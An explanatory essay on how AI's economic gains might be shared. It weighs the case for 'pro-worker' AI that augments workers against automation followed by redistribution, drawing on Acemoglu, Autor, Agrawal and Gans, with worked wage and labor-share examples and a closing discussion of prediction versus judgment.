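# Can the benefits of AI be shared broadly? The case for tools that make people more capable

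## The argument for AI as a tool, and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a trained person, such as translating a contract, reading a scan or writing a computer program. Economists, technologists and campaigners disagree about how its benefits should reach the public. One group wants developers to build AI mainly as a tool that helps people do better work, or work they couldn't do before. They think this is the surest way to spread the gains, because people would keep earning them through their work. Another group expects machines to take over most work and wants to share the proceeds afterwards through taxes, cash payments or stakes in the companies.

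*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of US workers worried about what AI would do to their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42 percent thought it would reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not use it. Using AI does not seem to have reassured workers, though the people who use it most may also hold the jobs most exposed to it.

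### The argument in five premises

According to the argument for AI as a tool, most people live on what they earn, and they earn well when employers need something that not everybody can do. AI that extends what workers can do keeps employers needing them, while AI that does the work instead makes them easier to do without. Companies could build either kind, but they have reasons to build too much of the kind that replaces workers. Governments, unions and large customers could change those reasons. With AI as a tool, people would also keep a say over their own work, which is worth something apart from the money.

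That makes five premises:

1. The direction of AI is a choice.
2. Augmentation (a tool makes a person better at a task the person still does, or able to do a new one) spreads gains more widely than automation (a machine takes over a task that people did before).
3. Human agency, people's power to make and carry out decisions that shape their lives, work and institutions, has value beyond income.
4. Markets left alone supply too little augmentation.
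5. Steering, meaning policy or bargaining that changes which kinds of AI companies build and adopt, can correct this.

A person can reject some of these claims and still accept others. Someone who doubts that augmentation pays workers better can still want it for the sake of agency, and someone who thinks markets already supply plenty of helpful tools can welcome the tools but oppose the policies. But the whole argument fails if competition or the technology itself fixes the direction of AI, because then no one can choose a different one.

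The weak form of the claim about choice is easy to accept. A company can sell schools a program that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle, or it can try to sell them a replacement for the teacher, and somebody chooses between the two. Acemoglu and colleagues add an engineering reason to prefer the helper. A system that works alone has to be almost flawless nearly all the time because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, while a helper can be useful even if it makes some. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor diagnose better even though it isn't a perfect guide. This is a good reason for many tasks today, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable, so it can't support the argument alone for long.

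The argument that augmentation spreads gains more widely depends on workers' knowledge staying scarce. When a machine takes over what a worker knew how to do, employers get a cheap substitute for that knowledge, and the worker loses bargaining power along with the task. This happened to telephone switchboard operators. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker* (2026) contrasts them with the blogger's own job, which the internet changed but did not eliminate. The blogger used to walk to the library stacks to look up a cited article, but now checks many more of them because each takes only a moment at the desk.

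Supporters of this premise also put limits on it. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types and say that only one, the type that creates new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers. Making people faster at what they already do can lower the price of their output so much that their pay falls. In an interview on Social Science Space, Acemoglu said his favorite term for what augmentation should mean is "creating new tasks." He added that automation is "not our enemy" but that excessive automation is.

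Some critics think the category of pro-worker AI is confused. The paper annoyed the economist Joshua Gans, who wrote in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that after reading it he did not know what pro-worker AI really was and doubted that anyone did. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that whether a technology helps workers depends on how much more people buy once it makes something cheaper, which no engineer can build into a product. Tadepalli is right that nobody can tell from the tool alone how it will affect wages, but the tool still makes a difference. With demand unchanged, a tool that leaves a task to a person also leaves that person work to sell.

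The claim about agency doesn't depend on these economic arguments. A person could receive a generous income and still have no influence over how anything around them works. Those who favor redistribution reply that people find purpose without wages, and a response to Acemoglu in Boston Review mentions that 15 million people actively volunteer in the United Kingdom, about half the number of paid employees. This is decent evidence about meaning but much weaker evidence about power, because a society that needs nobody's labor has one less reason to listen to people.

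Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets would get the mix wrong because of incentives and ideology. Leading firms see more money in automating expertise than in making it more valuable, and the AI field treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the pull toward imitating people the Turing Trap. Acemoglu has since described a standoff between businesses and technology companies, reported in the Indian news agency IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). Businesses plan for automation because they assume technology companies will only ever offer them that, and technology companies conclude from those plans that there is no market for anything else. If this account is correct, both sides could be acting sensibly and still miss a product that both would prefer.

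Steering is meant to break that kind of deadlock. The proposals include public purchasing in health care and education, research grants, equal tax treatment for hiring people and buying software, antitrust cases and a voice for workers in how employers use AI. Tadepalli divides them into policies that try to change the technology and policies that change market incentives. He thinks the first kind is hopeless because no grant-maker can certify a tool as good for workers. He finds the second coherent but regards it as redistribution under a nicer name. That stretches the term, which usually means moving income after people have earned it. A tax code that stops favoring software over staff changes who gets hired in the first place.

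### Licklider's partnership and its heirs

The hope for a partnership between people and computers is older than the argument about wages. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), a computer scientist at MIT, wanted people to set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. At the time, using a computer meant handing a problem to a programmer and waiting days for a printout. His evidence for this division of labor was modest. He tracked only his own working hours, in the spring and summer of 1957, and acknowledged that the sampling was inadequate. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant hunting for information, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. Once the graphs were plotted, he saw the answer immediately.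 He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from a worse arrangement he already saw around him. Some large control systems had been meant to be fully automated but fell short, so their operators were there to help the machine, mostly by doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. The distinction still matters because a job that combines a person and a machine can be either arrangement, and you can't tell which from the job title.

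A few paragraphs after the sentence that economists now like to quote, Licklider conceded it was entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what people then considered uniquely human work. The founding text of the tool argument was therefore a case for using AI as a tool in the meantime. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership between people and machines and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider wrote, and he expected those years to be the most creative in history. He promised that the partnership would improve people's thinking, whereas later writers promise better pay.

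Labor economists supplied the part of the argument about pay. Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and their MIT colleague David Autor define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Acemoglu has since made the case to general readers. His *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026) argued in July that digital technology had increased inequality over forty years and that AI could take a different path. A month earlier he had published "Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right" in *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI. Microsoft AI funds the quarterly, according to The Library Project's bookshop listing, *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026).

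The essay, which was published in Chinese in October as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), starts with how differently people and AI models learn. People generalize from a few examples, by trial and error and by watching each other, while models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. Acemoglu argues that because of this difference, it makes more sense to combine them than to have one imitate the other. He also expects replacement to be slow. In 2024 he estimated that AI would take over no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He assumed that AI would become able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy, and that employers would automate about a quarter of that work in the same period.

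Acemoglu grants in the same essay that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected. One of his reasons for building tools is that an AI that cannot do every task in an occupation has to work alongside the people who do the rest. That reason applies to fewer jobs as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. His other reasons, about inequality and about what people are owed, do not depend on what AI is unable to do.

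Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reached a similar slogan from a very different starting point, the value of personal agency. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, he says the use people will make of superintelligence is an "open question". He welcomes abundance but thinks it would mean more for everyone to have a personal AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". The letter contains no proposal about wages. Zuckerberg expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, preferably through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta sells.

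Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued in essays since 2023 for technology that disperses power and keeps people in control of it. He worries mainly about who ends up in charge, and less about what people earn.

These people agree that AI should be a tool that makes people more capable, but they would disagree about most of what follows from that. The economists' argument depends on augmentation raising the value of work, while Zuckerberg's does not. Acemoglu also counts the digital advertising business model among the causes of the problem and wants a tax on digital ads, which would fall squarely on Meta.

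### The plan to automate first

The clearest statement of the opposite ambition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The definition covers only what these systems can do, so a company could in principle build them and sell them as assistants. But when a system does a job better than a person and costs less, employers have a reason to replace the person, whatever they think of automation.

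The charter commits OpenAI to broadly distributed benefits without saying how it would distribute them. Another company page, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, was a little more specific in 2024. It said the company's capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn, would let it redistribute profits as AI grew more powerful. The Boston Review response gives a more general version of this alternative to building tools, in which society would separate income from work for some people and support them through redistribution. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess which tools will help workers or to keep people in tasks that machines do better. Its weakness is that people would receive money only as long as those with the power to send it continued to do so.

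OpenAI now says it wants AI to empower people rather than automate everything. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted the change of tone when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued new principles in April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists empowerment among them and adds that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can take part in creating value. On May 1, Altman posted that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people". In June, he and the company's chief scientist went further in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and calling it unfulfilling and dangerous.

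The same June statement names an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals and says AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki reconcile this goal with the idea of AI as a tool by giving people the job of deciding what is worth doing. That may be enough for people's agency, but it is an incomplete plan for their pay, since an economy may need far fewer people to choose the goals than it once needed to do the work. OpenAI has clearly adopted the language of the tool argument, but its charter's definition of AGI describes a different product.

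### The economic terms

Comparing the two plans requires a few definitions. A task is a unit of work that produces something of value, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Productivity here means output per hour of work. The real wage is pay measured by what it buys, so a 5 percent raise in a year when prices rise 5 percent leaves it unchanged. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. For a single sector, it is the fraction of value added, which is the sector's sales minus the materials and services it buys. Pass-through is the fraction of a productivity gain that workers receive as higher pay.

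A simple identity connects them, as long as the same prices convert both pay and output into real terms:

labor share = real hourly pay ÷ output per hour

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of value added, and then productivity rises by 10 percent and real hourly pay by 4 percent, a pass-through of 0.4. The labor share falls to 60 × 1.04 ÷ 1.10, or about 56.7 percent. Workers are better off but receive a smaller share of what they produce, so people can describe the same year as a gain or a loss for workers.

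### Where a saving of $100,000 goes

A productivity gain reaches people by five routes: pay, jobs, prices, ownership and public spending. None of these reaches everyone. Higher pay doesn't help people without work, lower prices help only those who buy the product, and profits go to those who own shares.

A hypothetical tax preparation firm employs ten accountants, who each work 2,000 hours a year and cost $50 an hour in pay and benefits. The firm files 5,000 returns a year and charges $400 for each. An AI tool cuts the work on each return from 4 hours to 3.6, which saves 2,000 hours, or $100,000, a year.

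When competition is strong, clients can go to other firms, accountants can go to other employers, and several vendors sell similar tools, so the tool costs next to nothing. The firm's rivals buy it too. The saving is $20 a return, and any firm that tries to keep it loses clients to one that doesn't, so before long everyone charges $380 and the clients get the whole $100,000. The owners make extra money only in the months before their rivals catch up, which leaves very little new profit to tax.

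What happens to jobs depends on how clients respond to the lower price. If they want no more returns than before, the firm needs only nine accountants, and the $100,000 that clients save equals what the tenth used to cost. To keep all ten busy, the firm would have to file about 5,556 returns, 11 percent more, in response to a 5 percent price cut. That could happen if many people have been going without the service, but it probably won't if most people already buy it once a year. Tadepalli's example of this problem is fertilizer, which raises farm output without automating any farm task. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms end up needing fewer workers.

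Pay could rise or fall. If the tool makes experienced accountants more valuable, employers will bid for them and their pay will rise. If it lets novices do the same work, the novices will compete for the jobs and pay will fall.

If competition is weak, with only one such firm in the area and nowhere else for its accountants to work, the firm holds its price at $400, cuts one job and makes $100,000 more in profit. A textbook monopolist would usually lower the price a little to attract more clients. At the US federal rate of 21 percent on company profits, $21,000 goes to the government and $79,000 to the owners. But the government also loses the taxes on the tenth accountant's pay, so public revenue may not rise until that person finds other work.

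Workers with a union, or with knowledge the firm cannot easily replace, could claim some of that profit. If the nine who remain won $27,000 of it, they would get $3,000 each. Strong competition between firms would leave no such profit to bargain over, so competition that helps clients does not always help staff. But if only one company sells the tool, it can charge close to $100,000 a year, and most of the gain goes to that company's shareholders, however strongly the tax preparers compete.

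A different tool might leave the 4 hours unchanged but let the accountants advise small businesses on questions they used to refer elsewhere, bringing in $100,000 a year in new fees. Rivals with the same tool could still drive those fees down, and the owners could still keep most of what is left. But the firm could not collect the money by cutting a job, because the fees come in only while the accountants do the advising.

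## What separates augmenting workers from automating them

One of the tax firm's tools cut the hours each return took, and the other gave its accountants a new service to sell. Economists study this difference with a model in which companies divide tasks between people and machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used such a model to work out why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades.

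### Pay when machines take over tasks

In its simplest form, the model needs only the labor share identity, turned around:

wage = labor share × output per worker

Suppose making a product takes twenty tasks, each accounting for the same share of its cost. People do twelve and machines do eight, so workers receive 60 percent of the value added and the owners of the machines receive 40 percent. Then machines take over two more tasks, and the labor share falls to 50 percent. If output per worker stayed the same, pay would fall by a sixth. Output per worker has to rise by 20 percent (60 ÷ 50 = 1.2) to keep pay where it was, and by more than that for workers to get a raise.

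When automation raises output per worker, part of the increase comes simply from having fewer workers. If ten people now make what twelve used to make, output per worker is up 20 percent. But if the new machines cost as much as the two people they replaced, no money is left for raises. Pay goes up only if the machines cost less than that, and the two displaced workers may hold pay down by competing for other jobs.

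Now suppose the product changes, so that a new task for a person replaces one that a machine did. People do eleven of the twenty tasks, and the labor share recovers to 55 percent. If output per worker is still 20 percent higher than at the start, pay is 55 × 1.2 ÷ 60 = 1.10 times what it was. That is a 10 percent raise in a year when pay would not have changed without the new task. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor, which they call the reinstatement effect.

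Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain why pay may not follow productivity as closely as many people expect. Employers setting pay consider how much one more worker would add to output, and automation can lower that amount while raising what the average worker produces. In a factory where machines do nearly everything, output per worker is very high, but an extra worker may add very little.

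### How a better tool can lower pay

Augmentation leaves tasks with people, so it hardly changes the labor share in this model. It can still cost workers hours or pay.

Take a trade in which labor is the only cost, and a tool that doubles what each worker makes in an hour. Competition then halves the price. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *e*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity, halving the price makes customers buy 2^e times as much. Each unit takes half as long to make, so the hours of work change by a factor of

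2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e−1)

If *e* is 0.5, the factor is about 0.71, so hours fall by about 29 percent. If *e* is 1, customers buy twice as much and hours stay the same. If *e* is 2, hours double.

This assumes that hourly pay stays the same and that workers leave the trade when it no longer has work for them. Often they can't leave, because they know no other trade. If they all keep working, output doubles and the price has to fall until customers buy all of it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price must fall to a quarter of its original level. Each worker then produces twice as much at a quarter of the price, so pay halves. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by only 29 percent and pay rises by 41 percent.

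The tool is the same in both cases and only demand differs, which was Tadepalli's point.

### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues start from the idea that know-how is worth paying for only if employers need it and it is scarce. School crossing guards keep children safe and typically earn about $40,000 a year in the United States. Air traffic controllers keep airplanes safe and earn about $145,000. A guard needs one to three days of training, while a controller needs years. A school short of guards can train some parents, but an airport short of controllers can't use crossing guards instead.

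Their five types of technology differ in how they affect this scarcity and the labor share. Most of the examples come from electrical work.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
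| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

A cable-installing robot could make cabling so cheap that buildings used far more of it, but electricians would no longer get that work, and their knowledge of installing cable would be worth little in their next job. Fiber-optic networks had the opposite effect because electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain systems that nobody had needed to understand before. The pulse oximeter let a medical technician measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, an existing task that had once required one person to draw blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

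The paper's main example is a set of three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. About 161,000 Americans did this job in 2024, at a median salary of $79,000. The job requires vocational training and a federal certificate.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator monitors the work through a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Airlines would have no reason to pay for skills they no longer needed. Acemoglu and colleagues expect that mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

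The AMT Assistant helps trained aviation maintenance technicians (AMTs) by recommending tests and repairs, filling in paperwork and creating practice cases. Mechanics who use it can handle rare faults that they couldn't before. But novices can also use it to do work that airlines used to give to senior mechanics, who may object to the competition.

AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers take nobody's job.

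Only Liftoff, which creates new tasks, helps some workers without hurting others. This is what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by "unambiguously pro-worker". A tool that speeds up existing work can lower the price of that work enough to hurt the people who do it. A leveling tool brings in competitors for people who already had the skill. New tasks avoid both problems, at least at first, because they add work that needs scarce knowledge nobody yet depends on for a living.

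Liftoff is a clearer example than most real tools will be, because the demand for spacecraft mechanics comes from the rocket companies and the software only helps people meet it. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such tools may be rare. They also say that it isn't enough for jobs to be new. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but almost anyone could learn them quickly, so the pay was low. They consider these jobs closer to "more work" than to "new work".

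Real tools are also harder to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an AI assistant that helps engineers and electricians diagnose faulty machinery, and it has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no data on pay. The US patent office has an AI search tool that finds documents similar to one an examiner has already picked out. If examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons than they could before, the tool has given them a new task. If they only get through applications faster, it has saved labor and may not make their expertise more valuable. The office's managers will strongly influence which of these happens, and they could later choose differently without changing the software.

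### Would education fail the test?

Gans thinks three economists' definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. It requires the technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable when few people have it. His counterexample is education. People who could read and write did very well when hardly anyone else could, and they lost that advantage once schools taught everyone, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers.

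But scarcity depends on demand as well as supply, so a skill can become more valuable even as more people learn it, as long as employers' need for it grows faster than the supply. Johnson's short definition of pro-worker AI in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* focuses on demand: "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise".

Scarce skills can also become common over time. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by Autor and three colleagues on Americans in newly created kinds of jobs. These workers earned more than similar workers in older kinds of jobs, and the premium was highest for the newest work and declined as more people learned to do it. The premium was four times as large for new work created by technology as for new work created by changing tastes or an aging population. Workers as a group can keep earning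 these premiums even as each skill becomes common, if new kinds of work keep arriving.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but Gans is still right about education. Schools mostly spread skills that other people already have, which makes them expertise-leveling, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the effect of leveling on workers ambiguous, not harmful. They even want looser licensing rules so that nurse practitioners can do more of what doctors do, which suggests that they aren't trying to protect experts' pay. But "pro-worker" is a misleading name for a test that universal literacy would fail, because a technology can do workers a great deal of good even though some of them lose by it.

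Acemoglu and colleagues don't apply the test strictly themselves. They call a chatbot on a Chinese delivery platform a straightforward case of pro-worker AI. It handles phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments, who used to get worse reviews than other couriers, and it closed that gap. But phoning customers was not a new task, and the chatbot let more people compete for the same deliveries. They seem to count it as pro-worker because it is obviously beneficial.

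### Whose task the machine takes

Since 1865, London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test called the Knowledge, which requires them to memorize the city's streets. Most study for three or four years. A phone now finds the route for free. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) point out in *The Turing Transformation* that this both automated the drivers' rarest skill and augmented everyone who could drive but had never learned the map. Combined with an app that matches drivers to passengers, phone navigation let millions of people do the work.

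The US figures from Acemoglu and colleagues fit this description. They counted about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, a rise of 170 percent, although the main text of their paper puts it at around 60 percent. Over the same years, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Some of this drop may come from part-time drivers, because the figures are for annual income, not hourly pay.

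Under the five types, ride-hailing combines automation and leveling, and Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call it pro-worker. They acknowledge that it was good for the new drivers, who now vastly outnumber the old ones and evidently preferred this work to their alternatives. Self-driving taxis, already spreading across US cities, could take the work from both groups.

Agrawal and colleagues think such cases undermine the distinction between automation and augmentation. In their model, a job combines a task that needs a rare skill with a task that anyone can do. Splitting the job between two people takes so much coordination that employers hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks.

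In an example that fits the model, one skilled worker earns $100 a day in a job, and two unskilled workers earn $80 each from self-employment. Software then takes over the skilled task, and all three can do the work that remains. Employers compete for them and, after paying for the software, can offer $90 each. The skilled worker loses $10 a day and the other two gain $10 each. Their combined earnings rise from $260 to $270 and are shared more equally, although no new task has appeared. If everyone had been skilled at the start, the software would not have opened the job to anyone new. It could only have lowered pay from $100 toward $90, even if employers merely threatened to buy it.

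As with the tax firm's tool, a software company without competitors could take most of this gain. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that will happen with AI.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue the reverse, that augmentation can leave many workers worse off. Computers and the internet did things that no person could do, so by the usual definition they augmented human intelligence. But they raised the pay of highly educated people most and displaced many bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers in the middle. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it matters less whether a machine takes over a task than whose task it is. Diagnostic software, for instance, might reduce the pay of America's 760,000 physicians and surgeons while letting its 3 million registered nurses do more. The argument rests on a model and some well-chosen examples, so it shows that automation can help most workers but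 not how often it does. It also makes a general preference for tools labeled as augmentation hard to defend.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor, but in 2023 they went on a long strike in which AI was one of the issues. Both technologies automate work that writers used to do, so both fall under the same one of the five types. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the different reactions to which work each technology takes over. The word processor saved writers the labor of retyping and correcting drafts, while AI threatens to make it cheap to craft stories, which is what studios pay writers to do.

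In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) built a theory around this distinction and tested it on four decades of US data. They assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over, and that people who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes more specialized, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If they take over the hard tasks instead, more people qualify and pay falls.

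Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the theory. Computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs. For accounting clerks this was mostly basic bookkeeping, and the problems that needed judgment remained. Between 1980 and 2018 their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the calculating and checking, which had taken some training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

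To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks in 1977 and 2018 and matched them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by how specialized the words in its description were. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, its pay rose by 18 percent and its employment fell. Apart from this effect, occupations that gained tasks also gained workers.

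Unusual vocabulary is an indirect measure of expertise, though it does predict pay among people with similar education. A bigger uncertainty is why the number of accounting clerks fell. The theory attributes the decline to a shortage of qualified people, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may plausibly have needed fewer clerks once each could do more. The 39 percent raise also went only to people who held the job in 2018, not to those who had lost it by then.

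Automation can also lower the skill a job requires at one point and raise it later. Scanners and inventory software took much of the thinking out of warehouse work at companies such as Amazon. If robots now take over the lifting and fetching, the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them.

### What happened after earlier waves of automation

Britain's cotton workers experienced a good and a bad version of automation within a few decades. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how plentiful, cheap yarn created well-paid work for handloom weavers, who turned it into cloth at home. Many former spinners became weavers too. Machines had not yet taken over weaving, and cheaper yarn raised the demand for it.

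Then factories adopted power looms. Real wages for handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably reacting to what had happened to the weavers.

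Power looms may not explain the whole collapse. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so its good years had drawn thousands of people into it. Workers also had little power to demand a share of the gains, because they had no legal right to bargain collectively and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that shared prosperity needs both the right technology and workers with some power. They date it in Britain to after about 1850, which was too late for most of the weavers. By then, railways, technical work and office jobs were supplying new tasks.

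The labor share in the United States rose during the first eighty years of the twentieth century and has fallen only since then. If automation had been the only force, it would have shrunk throughout. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the labor share fell from 58 to 52 percent of national income in recent decades. In manufacturing it fell much further, from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. By the identity at the start of this section, output per manufacturing worker had to grow by 61 percent over those years before pay could rise.

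Acemoglu and colleagues believe new tasks did the most to offset automation before 1980. Jobs that automation created indirectly in other industries seem to have mattered fairly little in the postwar United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the later slowdown in employment to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry data instead of counting tasks, so they could mistake another cause of a lower labor share, such as weaker unions, for automation.

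Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues (2024) measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers* by collecting eight decades of new job titles and linking them to US census records. About three-fifths of workers in 2018 were in specialties introduced after 1940, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*. Data scientists are a recent example. US statistical agencies first recognized the occupation in 2018, and by 2024 it employed 246,000 people at a median salary of $113,000.

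The count is good evidence that work doesn't run out when machines take over old tasks. But it covers 78 years, and a person who loses a job can't wait that long. The MIT Stone Center reports a smaller figure for a shorter span, with 18 percent of US workers in 2011 to 2023 in jobs introduced since 1970. In the four decades after 1940, many new jobs were middle-class factory and office jobs. MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows* describes how new work since then has often been either highly paid professional work or low-paid service work. Young and highly educated people are the most likely to get new jobs, and factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

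AI may not repeat this history. Earlier machines followed rules that someone had to write down, so people kept a new task at least until somebody had worked out its rules. Autor and Thompson point out that AI can learn from examples instead. They still expect new kinds of expertise to appear, but perhaps too slowly to make up for what workers lose, or out of reach of the people who need them. And new tasks raise the labor share only if people do them. If AI could learn each new task almost as soon as it appeared, the tasks in the twenty-task product could change every year without people ever doing more than ten of them.

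## What it means to automate a judgment rather than a task

If AI learns new tasks as fast as they appear, employers will need some other reason to keep people. The reason usually given is judgment. Altman and Pachocki, for example, want people to decide what is worth doing while AI does much of the work. How far judgment protects anyone's pay or influence depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three different things.

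### One prediction, two decisions

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define judgment narrowly enough to use in calculations. For them, prediction is using information you have to produce information you lack, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. Judgment is working out how good or bad each possible result of a decision would be. They regard the recent advances in AI as advances in prediction, and ask how cheaper prediction affects the value of judgment.

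Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose software estimates a 10 percent chance of fraud, and blocking an honest customer costs the bank $20. Blocking the payment then costs $18 on average (90 percent of $20). If a fraud costs $150, approving the payment costs $15 on average (10 percent of $150), so the bank should approve it. If a fraud costs $200, approving the payment costs $20 on average, so the bank should block it.

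The prediction is the same both times, and the judgment lies in the costs. With *p* for the chance of fraud, *L* for the loss from a fraud and *C* for the cost of blocking an honest customer, the bank should block a payment when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

With the 10 percent chance and the $20 cost, the decision switches at a loss of $180.

Somebody has to choose the $20 figure. Part of it is bookkeeping, such as the fee the bank loses. The rest depends on how much the bank cares about embarrassing a customer at a checkout, and on whose losses it counts. A parent whose card fails at a pharmacy late at night may lose far more than $20, and that loss won't appear in the bank's accounts unless the customer leaves.

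Better prediction can make it less important to know exactly how much a fraud costs. Suppose a bank's old software gave each of 1,000 payments a 10 percent chance of fraud. New software sorts the same payments into 900 with a 2 percent chance and 100 with an 82 percent chance. If a fraud costs $200 and blocking a legitimate payment costs $20, the bank used to block all 1,000 payments, which cost it $18,000. Now it approves the 900 and blocks the 100, and its losses fall to $3,960. It would make the same choices if a fraud cost anywhere from about $5 to $980, so nobody has to work out whether the right figure is $150 or $200, and the bank can automate the rule.

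The software in this example predicts so well that a rough judgment is good enough, though it hasn't learned to judge. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable as long as judging isn't too difficult, but that the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction lets a company automate the whole decision. In a related paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others, so people who expect judgment to stay valuable have to say which type they mean.

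Agrawal and colleagues also assume in their model that only people can judge. They presented the work at a conference in 2017 and thought the assumption reasonable because, outside some rudimentary experiments, no AI of the time could work out what people value. A language model can now read a bank's complaints and policies and suggest a cost for each refused payment. Its suggestion is a prediction of what the bank values, and the bank still has to decide whether to adopt it.

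### Weights, exceptions and authority

Judgment can mean setting aims and deciding how much each one matters, as with the costs in the fraud example. It can also mean handling cases that the rules don't cover, which is mostly how Acemoglu and colleagues use the word. They point out that there is no single best way to care for a cancer patient, write a legal brief or remodel a kitchen, so the people who do this work have to improvise. A bank employee also has to improvise when a customer calls from abroad after their phone was stolen and can't receive the security code.

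People also say "judgment" when they mean authority. Someone at the bank is allowed to release the payment, and someone is held responsible if the caller turns out to be a thief. Unlike setting weights or handling exceptions, authority isn't a skill, so a company can give it to software or withhold it regardless of how well the software decides.

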